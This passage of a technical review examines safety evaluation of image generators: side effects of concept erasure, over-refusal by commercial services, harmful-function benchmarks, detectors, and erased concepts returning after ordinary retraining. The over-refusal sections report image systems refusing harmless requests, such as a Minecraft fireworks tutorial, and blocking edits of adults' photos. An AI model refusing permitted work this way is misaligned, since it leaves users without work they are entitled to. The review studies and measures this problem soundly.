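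All seven methods score between 0.50 and 0.60, and four of them score higher than the base model. Moon and colleagues suspect that the rest of the picture is easier to generate when the model doesn't have to fit in the erased concept. If so, a method that scores the same as the base model may still have done some damage, so it is safer to compare the methods with each other.

Selective alignment has no results for harmful content such as nudity and violence, the main targets of most safety methods, because a harmful concept tends to affect the whole prompt. In a prompt about an air raid, the burning buildings and fleeing people are both the setting and the violence, so it is unclear which objects should remain once the violence is erased.

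*Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) shows models that lost stars when Van Gogh was erased, and fresh water when the tench, a freshwater fish, was erased. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) scores how well a model renders the other contents of prompts that name Van Gogh after his style is erased. The score fell, and the paper links the drop to roses, flowers and trees, which he often painted.

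Erasing "bench" can also make a model draw a wooden bird when the prompt asks for a wooden bench and a bird. A selective alignment question such as "is there a bird?" misses this fault, because the answer is still yes. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) call it attribute leakage in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, and their test for it is the most distinctive one in their benchmark, SEE. In the base model's images, the second object wrongly took on the first one's attribute 35% of the time. After erasure, this happened between 52% (UCE) and 61% (SPM) of the time.

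### Which neighbours suffer most

HUB's neighbours are a single list ordered by similarity. Amara and colleagues separate four kinds of relation in their benchmark, EraseBench, which has more than 100 concepts. A language model proposed related concepts, and people discarded those that image models could not draw reliably. Another model wrote more than ten prompts for each concept, from short to elaborate, and the researchers generated ten images per prompt. These are the percentages of images in which CLIP recognised the neighbour:

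| Relation | Base model | UCE | MACE | ESD | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking objects (cat, tiger) | 85.0 | 82.7 | 66.4 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Similar artists (Van Gogh, Cézanne) | 69.0 | 61.0 | 49.2 | 40.3 | 27.4 | 22.8 |
| Same category (goldfish, guppy) | 92.1 | 87.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 | 60.1 | 36.7 |
| Common pairs (lock, key) | 88.5 | 86.1 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 64.6 | 57.5 |

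As a proportion of the base model's score, scores for artists fall most with all five methods, although MACE and Receler lose more points in the "same category" group. Among the common pairs, erasure can also damage a concept that often occurs with the erased one but doesn't look like it. Removing "lock" with Receler, for example, cut the success rate for keys from 98% to 30%. An earlier version of the paper, *EraseBench* (2025), maps which parts of an image each word influences. "Cat" and "elephant" influenced separate regions, while the maps for "snake" and "turtle" each covered both animals.

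UCE again keeps the most neighbours but is the least effective at removing the erased concept. Among similar-looking objects, CLIP still recognised the erased concept in 42% of UCE's images, against 8% of Receler's. UCE also lowers the image quality of the neighbours it keeps. Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human feedback to score images for visible distortions, with higher scores being better. Removing "cat" with UCE lowered the score from 87.7 to 72.4, slightly below the scores for MACE and AdvUnlearn. Eleven people who compared 50 pairs of images generally preferred the base model's image quality to UCE's.

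*EMMA*, a benchmark presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, directly compares how erasing a concept affects similar and random concepts. Its 12 metrics (13 in another version) cover removal, retention, efficiency, image quality and bias. It includes 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 company logos and seven kinds of harmful content. For each erased concept, *EMMA* tests up to 15 random concepts and the five that ChatGPT named as most similar. For objects, the base model drew both groups correctly in about 94% of images. After erasure with MACE, the rates were 91.6% for random objects and 79.4% for similar ones. They were 87.8% and 74.6% after ESD, and 93.4% and 86.0% after UCE.

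The benchmark also uses prompts that describe a concept without naming it, such as a loyal companion with a wagging tail for "dog". MACE kept the erased object out of 98.6% of images when the prompt named it, but only 70.5% when the prompt was a long description. (The base model already left the object out of 23.2% of images for those descriptions.)

Some of EMMA's comparisons with the base model look doubtful. For objects, EMMA reports that UCE raises the time per image from 2.5 to 14.7 seconds, but UCE only changes the values of existing weights and should not slow the model. EMMA also reports that models treated with MACE draw other celebrities better than the base model does (89.9% against 78.7%). The edited models may have run with different software or settings, which would not affect the gap between random and similar objects within one method.

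Saha and colleagues built SEE from the same 79 objects, but added attributes. Size, colour and material can each take one of three values or be left out, which gives $4\times4\times4=64$ prompts per object and 5,056 in all. They tested six methods with four images per prompt. Measured with CLIP, accuracy on concepts that should have survived fell from 92% to 67% with UCE and to between 53% and 58% with the other five. Three vision-language models gave similar results. The losses were largest for concepts close to the target, both by CLIP similarity and by the number of attributes that differed.

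These losses are much larger than those in EMMA, where UCE lowered the score for random objects by only about one point. The prompts may explain the gap, since nearly all of SEE's prompts combine an object with attributes, and the structured tests of prompt adherence also showed large losses on combinations. Whatever the reason, a retention score can only be interpreted alongside the prompts used to measure it.

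### Changes in how people appear

An erasure can also change how a model draws people when the prompt leaves their gender or ethnicity open. To measure this, the *EMMA* researchers generated images for a neutral prompt ("a person"), for a reference group (men, or White people) and for another group $a$. With $f$ as the CLIP similarity between two images, the bias score is

$$B_a = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[f(I_{\text{neutral}}^{(i)},I_{\text{ref}}^{(i)})-f(I_{\text{neutral}}^{(i)},I_a^{(i)})\big].$$

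A positive score means "a person" looks more like the reference group. The base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, scored 0.005 for women, 0.031 for Black people and 0.021 for Asian people. ESD raised the score for women to between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on what it had removed.

*EMMA* concludes that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias, but its results support this only for gender. The scores for Black people fell to between 0.024 and 0.028, and those for Asian people fell or stayed the same. All these changes are around 0.01 or less on a similarity scale, and the paper gives no margins of error, so they are weak evidence of a change that users would notice.

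### Protecting neighbours without bringing the target back

One remedy is to add the neighbours to the list of concepts the method must preserve. Amara and colleagues tested this while removing "cat". Adding unrelated concepts such as "house" and "boat" did not prevent distortions. Adding similar animals such as tigers and panthers improved images of the neighbours, but the more they added, the more the cat reappeared. Their evidence is a set of example images, which shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

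Upman and colleagues propose a more selective edit, called CARE. They collect the value vectors of $M$ concepts worth keeping as the rows of a matrix $B$ and replace the target direction $t$ with

$$d = \Big(\tfrac1M B^\top B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t.$$

The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that overlap with the protected concepts, and a smaller $\gamma$ protects them more. In the toy example, with the banana as the only protected concept and $\gamma$ close to zero, $d$ points along $(\tfrac12,1,-\tfrac12)$. Its dot product with the banana's vector is zero, so the edit leaves the banana intact while still removing everything unique to Pikachu.

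In tests on Snoopy, CARE removed the target slightly better than AdaVD and lowered the FID for Mickey Mouse from 5.7 to 4.4. But when removing Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE left more of Mickey than AdaVD did, with CLIPScores of 22.6 and 19.9 respectively. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes another approach, which automatically finds the concepts most similar to the target and reinforces them during the edit.

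Wang and colleagues argue that no method can avoid the trade-off completely. They represent a concept by the region that its prompts occupy in the model's cross-attention activations. The entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, $\gamma$ the average shift in activations for other concepts' prompts (not CARE's setting of the same name), and $L$ a limit on how much a given shift can change what appears in the image. Then

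$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

To stop producing the target, a model has to shift the activations that used to produce it, which also affects prompts for similar concepts that share those activations. The proof assumes that an image's content changes smoothly with the activations. It limits only the shift in activations, so it can't be used to predict how many images of tigers would be ruined by erasing cats.

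None of the 13 methods that Wang and colleagues tested combined strong removal of the target concept with strong preservation of its neighbours. Averaged over five targets, STEREO scored 18 out of 100 on preserving neighbours, and the target returned for 3.5% of indirect prompts. An indirect prompt for "horse", for example, describes a jockey at a racetrack. SEOT, which edits the prompt's embedding, scored 85 on preservation, but the target returned for 24.5% of indirect prompts. STEREO's preservation score was also lower for more entangled targets, at 32.0 for "castle" ($\kappa\approx0.27$) and 1.8 for "dog" ($\kappa\approx0.89$).

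The result for dogs overstates the damage, because part of what it measures is correct removal. The neighbours that the paper lists for "dog" are "puppy" and "labrador", and those for "horse" include "foal" and "mare". A method that removes dogs should also remove puppies, and EraseBench counts their disappearance as a success. Part of the rise with $\kappa$ may also come from animals whose neighbours are the same animal under another name. Castles have fewer such synonyms, so STEREO's low score on them is better evidence of over-erasure.

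## Refusals and harmless requests in commercial services

The research covered so far depends on weights that anyone can download and edit. Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their main image models private, so an outside evaluator can only send requests and look at the responses, which come from a whole service rather than the image model alone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a classifier checks each request and may refuse it before it reaches the image model. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, then checks every input to the image model and every finished picture.

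A service like this can be safe because it refuses, whatever its image model would have drawn. An evaluation therefore also has to count over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. If a service refuses a share $r$ of harmless requests, and the pictures it does deliver have an average prompt adherence of $a$, a simple measure of its usefulness is

$$(1-r)\,a.$$

A service with an adherence of 0.95 that refuses 20% of harmless requests scores 0.76. One with an adherence of 0.85 that refuses 2% scores 0.83, so it is more useful despite following prompts less well.

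Outsiders also have no base model to compare with, so they can't measure how much the safety measures reduce adherence or image quality. They can't test robustness to benign fine-tuning either, because they can't retrain closed weights. The nearest equivalent is a change the provider makes. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a user in the lingerie trade complains that Google's model had started rejecting the kind of product photos it had made for months. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates why any result for a closed service needs a date.

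### OVERT

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first large benchmark for over-refusal in image generation. It has 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 harmful ones, in nine categories: privacy of individuals, privacy of organisations, copyright, discrimination, self-harm, sexual content, illegal activities, unethical or unsafe actions, and violence. DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model, and FLUX1.1 Pro both refused a harmless request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft.

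Cheng and colleagues based most of their harmless prompts on harmless questions in the WildGuardMix collection that language models tend to refuse. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash turn these questions into image requests and write variations. The questions about violence were too mild, and many of those about discrimination were nonsensical, such as why unicorns may not attend public schools, so Gemini wrote new prompts for these two categories.

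Gemini then removed any prompt it classified as harmful. Because Gemini had also written the prompts, people checked 100 per category, and more than 92% of those that Gemini had kept were harmless. Finally, an open model called Chameleon-7B responded to each prompt eight times, and the researchers kept only the prompts it refused often enough. OVERT's refusal rates are therefore for borderline requests, and the rates for everyday requests would be much lower.

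For the harmful set, Gemini rewrote a sample of 1,800 harmless prompts into harmful versions, so nearly every prompt in the sample has a harmful counterpart. The average results were:

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe response to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
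| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a safety checker | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

A safe response is either a refusal or a picture that at least two of three vision-language models judged harmless.

These figures are out of date, since OpenAI and Google have both released several newer image models, but the comparison between the two versions of DALL-E 3 is still useful. The website's refusal rate was higher than the developer interface's by 19 percentage points on harmful prompts and 33 points on harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues suspect that both use the same filters, with stricter settings on the website. An evaluator who tests a model through one of these routes may therefore learn little about how it behaves through the other.

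Across all the systems, Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between refusing harmless prompts and responding safely to harmful ones, and call this a fundamental trade-off. They appear to have counted each system's result in each of four broad groups of harm as a separate point. For the five overall averages in the table, the correlation is 0.7, which could easily have arisen by chance with so few systems. The developer version of DALL-E 3 also did better than FLUX1.1 Pro and Imagen 3 on both measures. So making a given filter stricter makes a system less useful, but a more accurate filter can improve both safety and usefulness.

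Some filters refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. For illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones, a difference too large to be chance. The ChatGPT website showed the same pattern (74% against 67%), but with only 100 prompts of each kind, that gap may be due to chance.

OVERT's labels are open to dispute. In one pair, the prompt labeled harmless describes a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes. The one labeled harmful describes a secret meeting in a warehouse where people chart such routes on a map, which many people would accept as a scene from a crime film. OVERT also treats educational use of copyrighted material as acceptable, so a refusal can count as an error even when it follows the provider's own policy. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that policies differ and show how to generate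 prompts for a stricter one, such as allowing only works by dead authors.

A service can also avoid refusing by quietly changing the request. When Gemini rewrote the harmless prompts about illegal activities to sound less risky, Imagen 3's refusal rate fell from 48% to 2%, but human checkers found that only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. Refusal rates don't measure this change in meaning, so an evaluator also has to compare the picture with the user's original words.

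### What developers report

OpenAI has published over-refusal figures of its own. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator that followed DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. It compares the service with filters alone and with an extra layer, in which the chatbot itself can decline to start the image generator. Converted into failure rates, the results are:

| Source of prompts | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with chatbot refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with chatbot refusals |
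|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers trying to break the safeguards | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automatically written attacks | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the outside testers' prompts, the chatbot layer reduced unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 8.5 points. The choice of prompts mattered even more, as the same complete system had an over-refusal rate of 17.0% on the automatically written prompts and 0.7% on the realistic ones. It produced unsafe output most often on the realistic prompts, possibly because the safeguards react to wording typical of deliberate attacks.

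Text prompts can't reveal every kind of over-refusal. At launch, OpenAI did not let users edit uploaded photos of children, which it identified with a classifier. As a precaution, it set the classifier to label borderline cases as children. In testing, the classifier failed to label 22% of photorealistic adults as adults, so some adults, especially young-looking ones, would have been unable to edit pictures of themselves.

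OpenAI's 2026 reports on two later models contain no over-refusal figures. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged that 685 of the resulting images (22.0%) broke the rules. The filters caught 658 of these, so 99.1% of outcomes were safe. In "thinking" mode, which OpenAI trained to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures, 6.7% of images broke the rules. The filters caught a smaller share of those (87.5%), but 99.2% of outcomes were still safe.

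These figures are valuable because outsiders can't normally separate the image model's behaviour from the filters'. But they cover the filters' decisions only on images that broke the rules. Another 2,427 images in the standard mode broke no rules, and the report omits how many of these the filters would also have blocked. Without that number, a reader can't tell an accurate filter from one that blocks almost everything.

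OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for a model released in September 2026, sorts the responses to adversarial prompts into three outcomes:

| Outcome | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5, Sunburst version | Images 2.5, Flare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 75.2% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| Unsafe image shown | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

The middle row counts every block as an unsafe generation prevented, and the report marks higher values as better, so a needless block would count as a success. The results also differ widely between policies, which the averages don't show. Sunburst blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but only 10.2% of those about wrongdoing, where it had its highest rate of unsafe images, 2.86%.

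OpenAI ran the same prompts through the old and new models, which is the closest these reports come to testing whether a model stays as safe after an update. None of the differences in unsafe images was statistically significant, so the results show no clear improvement or decline. The results already describe an older model, because OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*.

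Google instead reports usefulness as Elo scores, in its *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), for Nano Banana Pro, and the later *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026). People choose between pictures from two models, and the Elo formula converts their choices into ratings. In the February 2026 report, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2) has a rating of 1,129 for visual quality, against 975 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the Gemini model's pictures about 71% of the time. For overall preference, which combines adherence and quality, the ratings are 1,073 and 1,047, so people would prefer the Gemini model's pictures about 54% of the time.

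All three Google reports list safety policies and kinds of testing but give no unsafe rate or refusal rate for images. For more on safety, the February report refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which covers the underlying language model. That card has an entry for "unjustified refusals", but it appears among tests of text output and gives only a change from the previous model.

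OpenAI's and Google's 2026 reports can't be combined to compare their image models. OpenAI's two reports leave out prompt adherence and image quality, and Google's leave out safety measurements. Neither company's reports cover over-refusal on image requests or robustness to retraining.

An outside test provides a little of the missing information about Google. *A Safety Report* gives Google's Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52% on the T2ISafety benchmark, against 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro tends to soften a harmful request into a milder picture, while Seedream either blocks it or lets it through. Softening lowers the unsafe rate without adding refusals, but if a service also softens harmless requests, only a test of prompt adherence will detect the damage.

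### When following the prompt is the harm

The tests above mostly concern what a picture shows. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tests pictures that are harmful because of what they enable. It distinguishes five functions: helping someone carry out a harmful act, fabricating evidence, simulating an app or website to deceive people, imitating an authority, and presenting harmful content persuasively. A forged record or a cheerful cartoon poster that gives children unsafe advice about medicine may contain nothing shocking.

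Four software agents, all running GPT-5.4, planned, wrote and reviewed requests for such pictures. Five people then judged each request that passed, and at least four had to approve it. Of the 750 initial requests, 669 remained. Zhu and colleagues sent these to 11 image generators and had three multimodal models score the results from 1 to 5 on adherence (how well the picture matches the request), realised harm (how fully it contains the harmful content) and usability (how well it would serve the harmful purpose).

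| Generator | Refused | Adherence | Realised harm | Usability | Images with realised harm above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38% | 4.64 | 4.93 | 4.20 | 94.6% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 3.59% | 4.55 | 4.91 | 4.14 | 91.7% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 2.99% | 4.33 | 4.59 | 3.84 | 62.5% |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 2.84% | 4.39 | 4.67 | 3.91 | 70.6% |
| Nano Banana | 2.69% | 4.01 | 3.93 | 3.67 | 24.8% |
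| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 4.62 | 4.84 | 4.06 | 85.6% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54% | 4.09 | 4.37 | 3.73 | 38.4% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1.94% | 4.06 | 4.56 | 3.87 | 58.6% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.05% | 4.57 | 4.76 | 4.18 | 78.6% |
| Wan 2.7 Image Pro | 0.90% | 3.79 | 3.83 | 3.53 | 22.0% |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 3.73 | 3.68 | 3.46 | 16.6% |

The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average. GPT Image 2 refused the most but also had the highest adherence and the highest realised harm. Wan 2.7 Image refused almost nothing. It did the least harm per picture because it had the lowest adherence.

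Adherence and realised harm had a rank correlation of 0.96 across the 11 generators. Some of this correlation is built into the test, since the same judges compare the same picture with the same request for both scores. The main lesson for measurement is that the two scores overlap when a request is harmful, because a picture that follows such a request faithfully is also harmful.

An evaluation should score prompt adherence only on harmless prompts, because otherwise a service loses points for refusing harmful ones. Suppose that half of a test's prompts are harmful and that two services both score 5 on the harmless half. If the first service also scores 5 on the harmful half, it averages 5. If the second refuses every harmful prompt and each refusal counts as 1, it averages only 3.

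A better understanding of prompts can also make open models more dangerous. Leng and colleagues switched off all external filters and gave several models long, detailed versions of harmful prompts. On average, 28.0% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were unsafe, compared with 61.3% from Janus Pro, a multimodal language model that can also generate images.

OpenAI reports 99.1% safe outcomes for Images 2.0, which uses GPT Image 2. The FVH-Bench results seem to contradict this figure, but OpenAI used different prompts and graded pictures against its own policies. The filters may also have differed, as they apparently did for DALL-E 3.

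A picture could score 5 for harm without containing a working recipe or a usable identity document. Zhu and colleagues instructed the agents to write placeholders in place of dangerous details or real identifiers, and a picture could get full marks for reproducing those placeholders. The placeholders may also have made the services more likely to accept the requests. Fabricated evidence had the lowest average usability of the five functions (3.57), so a forgery could contain the requested content without being convincing.

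Refused requests get no harm score, so the averages cover only the pictures that a generator produced. To compare whole services, a reader can multiply the share of requests not refused by the share of pictures with realised harm above 4. Ignoring technical failures, the result is about 90% for GPT Image 2 and 17% for Wan 2.7 Image.

The study's larger gap is that it didn't test the 11 generators on a matching set of harmless requests. Zhu and colleagues made 200 harmless pictures, but only with GPT Image 2 and only to test detectors. The results therefore can't show whether GPT Image 2 refused more requests because it recognised harm better or because it was more cautious in general.

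### Detectors and harmful documents

Zhu and colleagues also ran detectors on 500 generated pictures that people had confirmed as harmful, along with the 200 harmless ones:

| Detector | Harmful pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, also given the prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
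| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 checking each harmful function | 90.8% | 0% |

The dedicated detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful pictures. ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless pictures at almost the same rate, so its flags were practically no help in telling them apart. If every picture in a test were harmful in this way, LlavaGuard, one of the two detectors behind SPQR's safety scores, would report an unsafe rate of about 1.6%. Giving Llama Guard 4 the prompt nearly tripled its detection rate, which suggests that much of the evidence of harm is in the request.

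The best method uses separate questions for each of the five functions. They cover whether the picture has the relevant content, whether that content is seriously harmful, whether the design supports the harm, and whether the context makes the content harmless. The questions follow the benchmark's definitions, so the method may do worse on harms that the benchmark leaves out.

The detector raised no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The pictures were also ordinary guides, notices, forms and everyday scenes, which are easier to recognise as harmless than a phishing page made for training or a prop document for a film. A provider would need to test such a detector on these harder cases to know how many legitimate requests it would block.

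## Whether safety survives ordinary retraining

Anyone can retrain an open model. Most people who do so want it to draw something harmless, such as their own dog, their company's products or a particular style of illustration. This benign fine-tuning can still undo a safety method.

Surviving benign fine-tuning is different from resisting attackers' prompts, though many papers also call the latter robustness. Attackers' prompts leave the model's weights unchanged, while benign fine-tuning changes them without any intent to cause harm. A method can pass one test and fail the other. For example, AdvUnlearn had the lowest attack success rate in the study by Yousaf and colleagues, but it is among the methods that harmless retraining damages most.

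### The first measurements

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues showed in *Unstable Unlearning* (October 2024) that retraining a model on harmless pictures could bring back erased content. Earlier research had assumed an owner who retrained the model on harmful pictures to recover that content. The team applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then retrained each model on other concepts of the same type. In one test they erased 100 celebrities and retrained the model on pictures of different celebrities. The share of pictures in which a face recogniser identified the erased celebrity rose from 14% to 95% with ESD and from 0.1% to 0.4% with UCE.

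They also erased self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, and used Q16 to measure the unsafe rate on I2P prompts that were especially likely to produce harmful pictures:

| Method | Unsafe rate before retraining | Unsafe rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| UCE | 64.9% | 67.0% |
| ESD | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| Scissorhands | 40.3% | 84.8% |
| SalUn | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| EraseDiff | 31.7% | 87.6% |

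UCE and SalUn changed least, but they had removed little to begin with. A small increase after retraining is therefore a good result only if the rate was already low.

Some retrained models generated erased concepts that nobody had requested. One generated a car when prompted for an airplane. Erased concepts can also return after very little training. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 steps were enough.

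In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) took models from which a concept had been erased and retrained them on ten other concepts, one after another. When the erased concept was a golf ball, the ten ranged from golf clubs and tennis balls to piano keyboards. A newer model, Stable Diffusion 3, generated 50 training pictures per concept, and a classifier removed any that showed a golf ball, so the retrained model is unlikely to have relearned golf balls from them. They counted a concept as revived when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of test pictures and the average CLIPScore came within 0.02 of the original model's. With ESD, golf balls went from 0% of the pictures to 54% and passed both thresholds after four concepts. They reached only 11% with UCE and 4% with Receler.

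Counting a concept as revived only when both thresholds are met can hide a safety failure. For nudity, the share of pictures that the classifier flagged rose from 16% to 70% with MACE and from 0% to 61% with Receler. *The Illusion of Unlearning* still lists nudity as not revived for either method, because the CLIPScores stayed too low. A safety evaluation should count a nude figure in the wrong setting, even though the picture may match the prompt too poorly to meet the CLIPScore threshold.

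Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, report plain unsafe rates, which are easier to interpret. They retrained all the weights for just 200 steps, with one image per step, and used NudeNet to check images generated from I2P's sexual prompts. The base model's unsafe rate was 36.0%. AdvUnlearn had cut this to 1.8%, but retraining on two harmless image collections raised it to 10.4% with DreamBench++ and 29.8% with DiffusionDB. ESD's rate rose from 6.8% to 16.6% with DreamBench++ and 22.1% with DiffusionDB. Which method looked safer therefore depended on the retraining images.

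### Why erased concepts come back

Retraining changes the weights to reduce the model's error on the new pictures. If some of those changes also help the model draw the erased concept, the concept can return even though none of the new pictures show it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues formalise this for a much simpler, linear diffusion model. Let $C$ be the space of directions that the erasure removed and $S$ the space of directions in which the new pictures push the weights. They prove that the part of the training gradient inside $C$ has a size of at least

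$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ grows with the noise level and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $S$ and $C$. They conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable. The bound doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because they define $\gamma$ as the smallest overlap that any direction in $S$ has with $C$. If the new pictures push the weights in even one direction unrelated to the erased concept, $\gamma$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The general idea remains plausible, but the proof covers only an unusual case.

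Studies of image classifiers support the idea that erasure often leaves the underlying ability in place. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) made classifiers forget certain training examples, then retrained them only on the examples they were supposed to keep. Accuracy on the forgotten examples rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports that many unlearning methods succeed mainly by breaking the link between a classifier's internal features and its final layer. If concept erasure similarly breaks the link between a word and the ability to draw what it names, ordinary training on captioned pictures could repair it.

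### How SPQR tests retraining

SPQR turned these findings into a standard test in November 2025. Alam and colleagues assume a user who adapts a safety-aligned model for an ordinary purpose and never checks whether it is still safe. The test has three depths of retraining:

- Adapter training leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small LoRA add-ons in the attention layers, for one to three passes through the data.
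- Cross-attention training changes only the layers that connect the prompt to the picture, for three to eight passes.
- Full retraining changes every weight in the denoising network, for 10 to 20 passes.

The harmless data also come in three kinds. The general set has about 5,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO. The multilingual sets pair such photographs with captions in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi, with about 5,000 pairs per language. The specialised sets contain either artwork, such as cartoons and oil paintings, or medical scans.

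After retraining, the evaluator gives the model harmful prompts again and uses NudeNet and LlavaGuard to measure how much the unsafe rate has changed. A formula turns the change into a robustness score, where higher is better. The table gives scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first three columns of scores use general data, and the last two use full retraining.

| Method | Full retraining | Cross-attention only | Adapters | Multilingual data | Artistic and medical data |
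|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
| EraseDiff | 0.726 | 0.692 | 0.942 | 0.502 | 0.865 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.872 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
| SPM | 0.684 | 0.619 | 0.571 | 0.363 | 0.604 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.756 | 0.819 |
| Scissorhands | 0.477 | 0.712 | 0.960 | 0.464 | 0.822 |
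| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 | 0.340 | 0.826 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.292 |
| FMN | 0.149 | 0.113 | 0.146 | 0.259 | 0.335 |

RECE and UCE, which calculate their edits directly instead of training the model, hold up best after full retraining on general data. UCE also changed little in the tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues. AdvUnlearn's poor score agrees with the results from Li and colleagues.

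The usual quality checks would not reveal the loss of safety, because prompt adherence and image quality, taken together, improved for all eleven methods after full retraining on general data. Training on MS-COCO images may explain part of the improvement in FID.

### What a robustness score means

SPQR defines robustness as

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in harmfulness after retraining. No change gives $R=0.5$, and any score above 0.5 means that retraining made the model safer. By this formula, RECE's 0.980 corresponds to a fall in harmfulness of 3.9 units.

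The units of harmfulness are unclear. If harmfulness were a fraction, $\Delta$ would lie between −1 and 1, and $R$ between 0.27 and 0.73. The published scores range from 0.011 to 1.000, so harmfulness cannot be a fraction.

If harmfulness is a percentage, the score is extremely sensitive to noise. If retraining has no real effect but sampling error moves the measured unsafe rate by two percentage points, the score would be 0.12 or 0.88, depending on the direction.

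SalUn's scores are also inconsistent with the percentage scale. Its safety score before retraining implies an unsafe rate of at most 0.8%, which can't fall by more than 0.8 points. If the safety and robustness scores come from the same harmful prompts, as seems likely, robustness can't exceed 0.69 on that scale, but the published robustness scores on general data are 0.726, 0.869 and 1.000.

So neither scale fits, and one author's web page for the paper links to no code that could settle the question. Judging by the scores, the researchers seem to have used a different formula. After full retraining on general data, the eleven methods have only seven different scores on the I2P prompts: 0.905, 0.819, 0.741, 0.670, 0.607, 0.497 and 0.100. To three decimal places, these equal $e^{-0.1}$, $e^{-0.2}$, $e^{-0.3}$, $e^{-0.4}$, $e^{-0.5}$, $e^{-0.7}$ and $e^{-2.3}$. This pattern is very unlikely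 to be a coincidence. The scores in the "full retraining" column above are also powers of $e$ to within 0.001, with exponents that are multiples of 0.02.

The actual rule was therefore probably

$$R = e^{-k\Delta},$$

with some constant $k$. Under this rule, 1 means no increase in harmfulness, and every lower score means a loss of safety. That fits the paper's discussion better, since it describes EraseDiff, with a score of 0.726, as losing safety in nearly every category of harm. Under the published formula, EraseDiff would have become safer.

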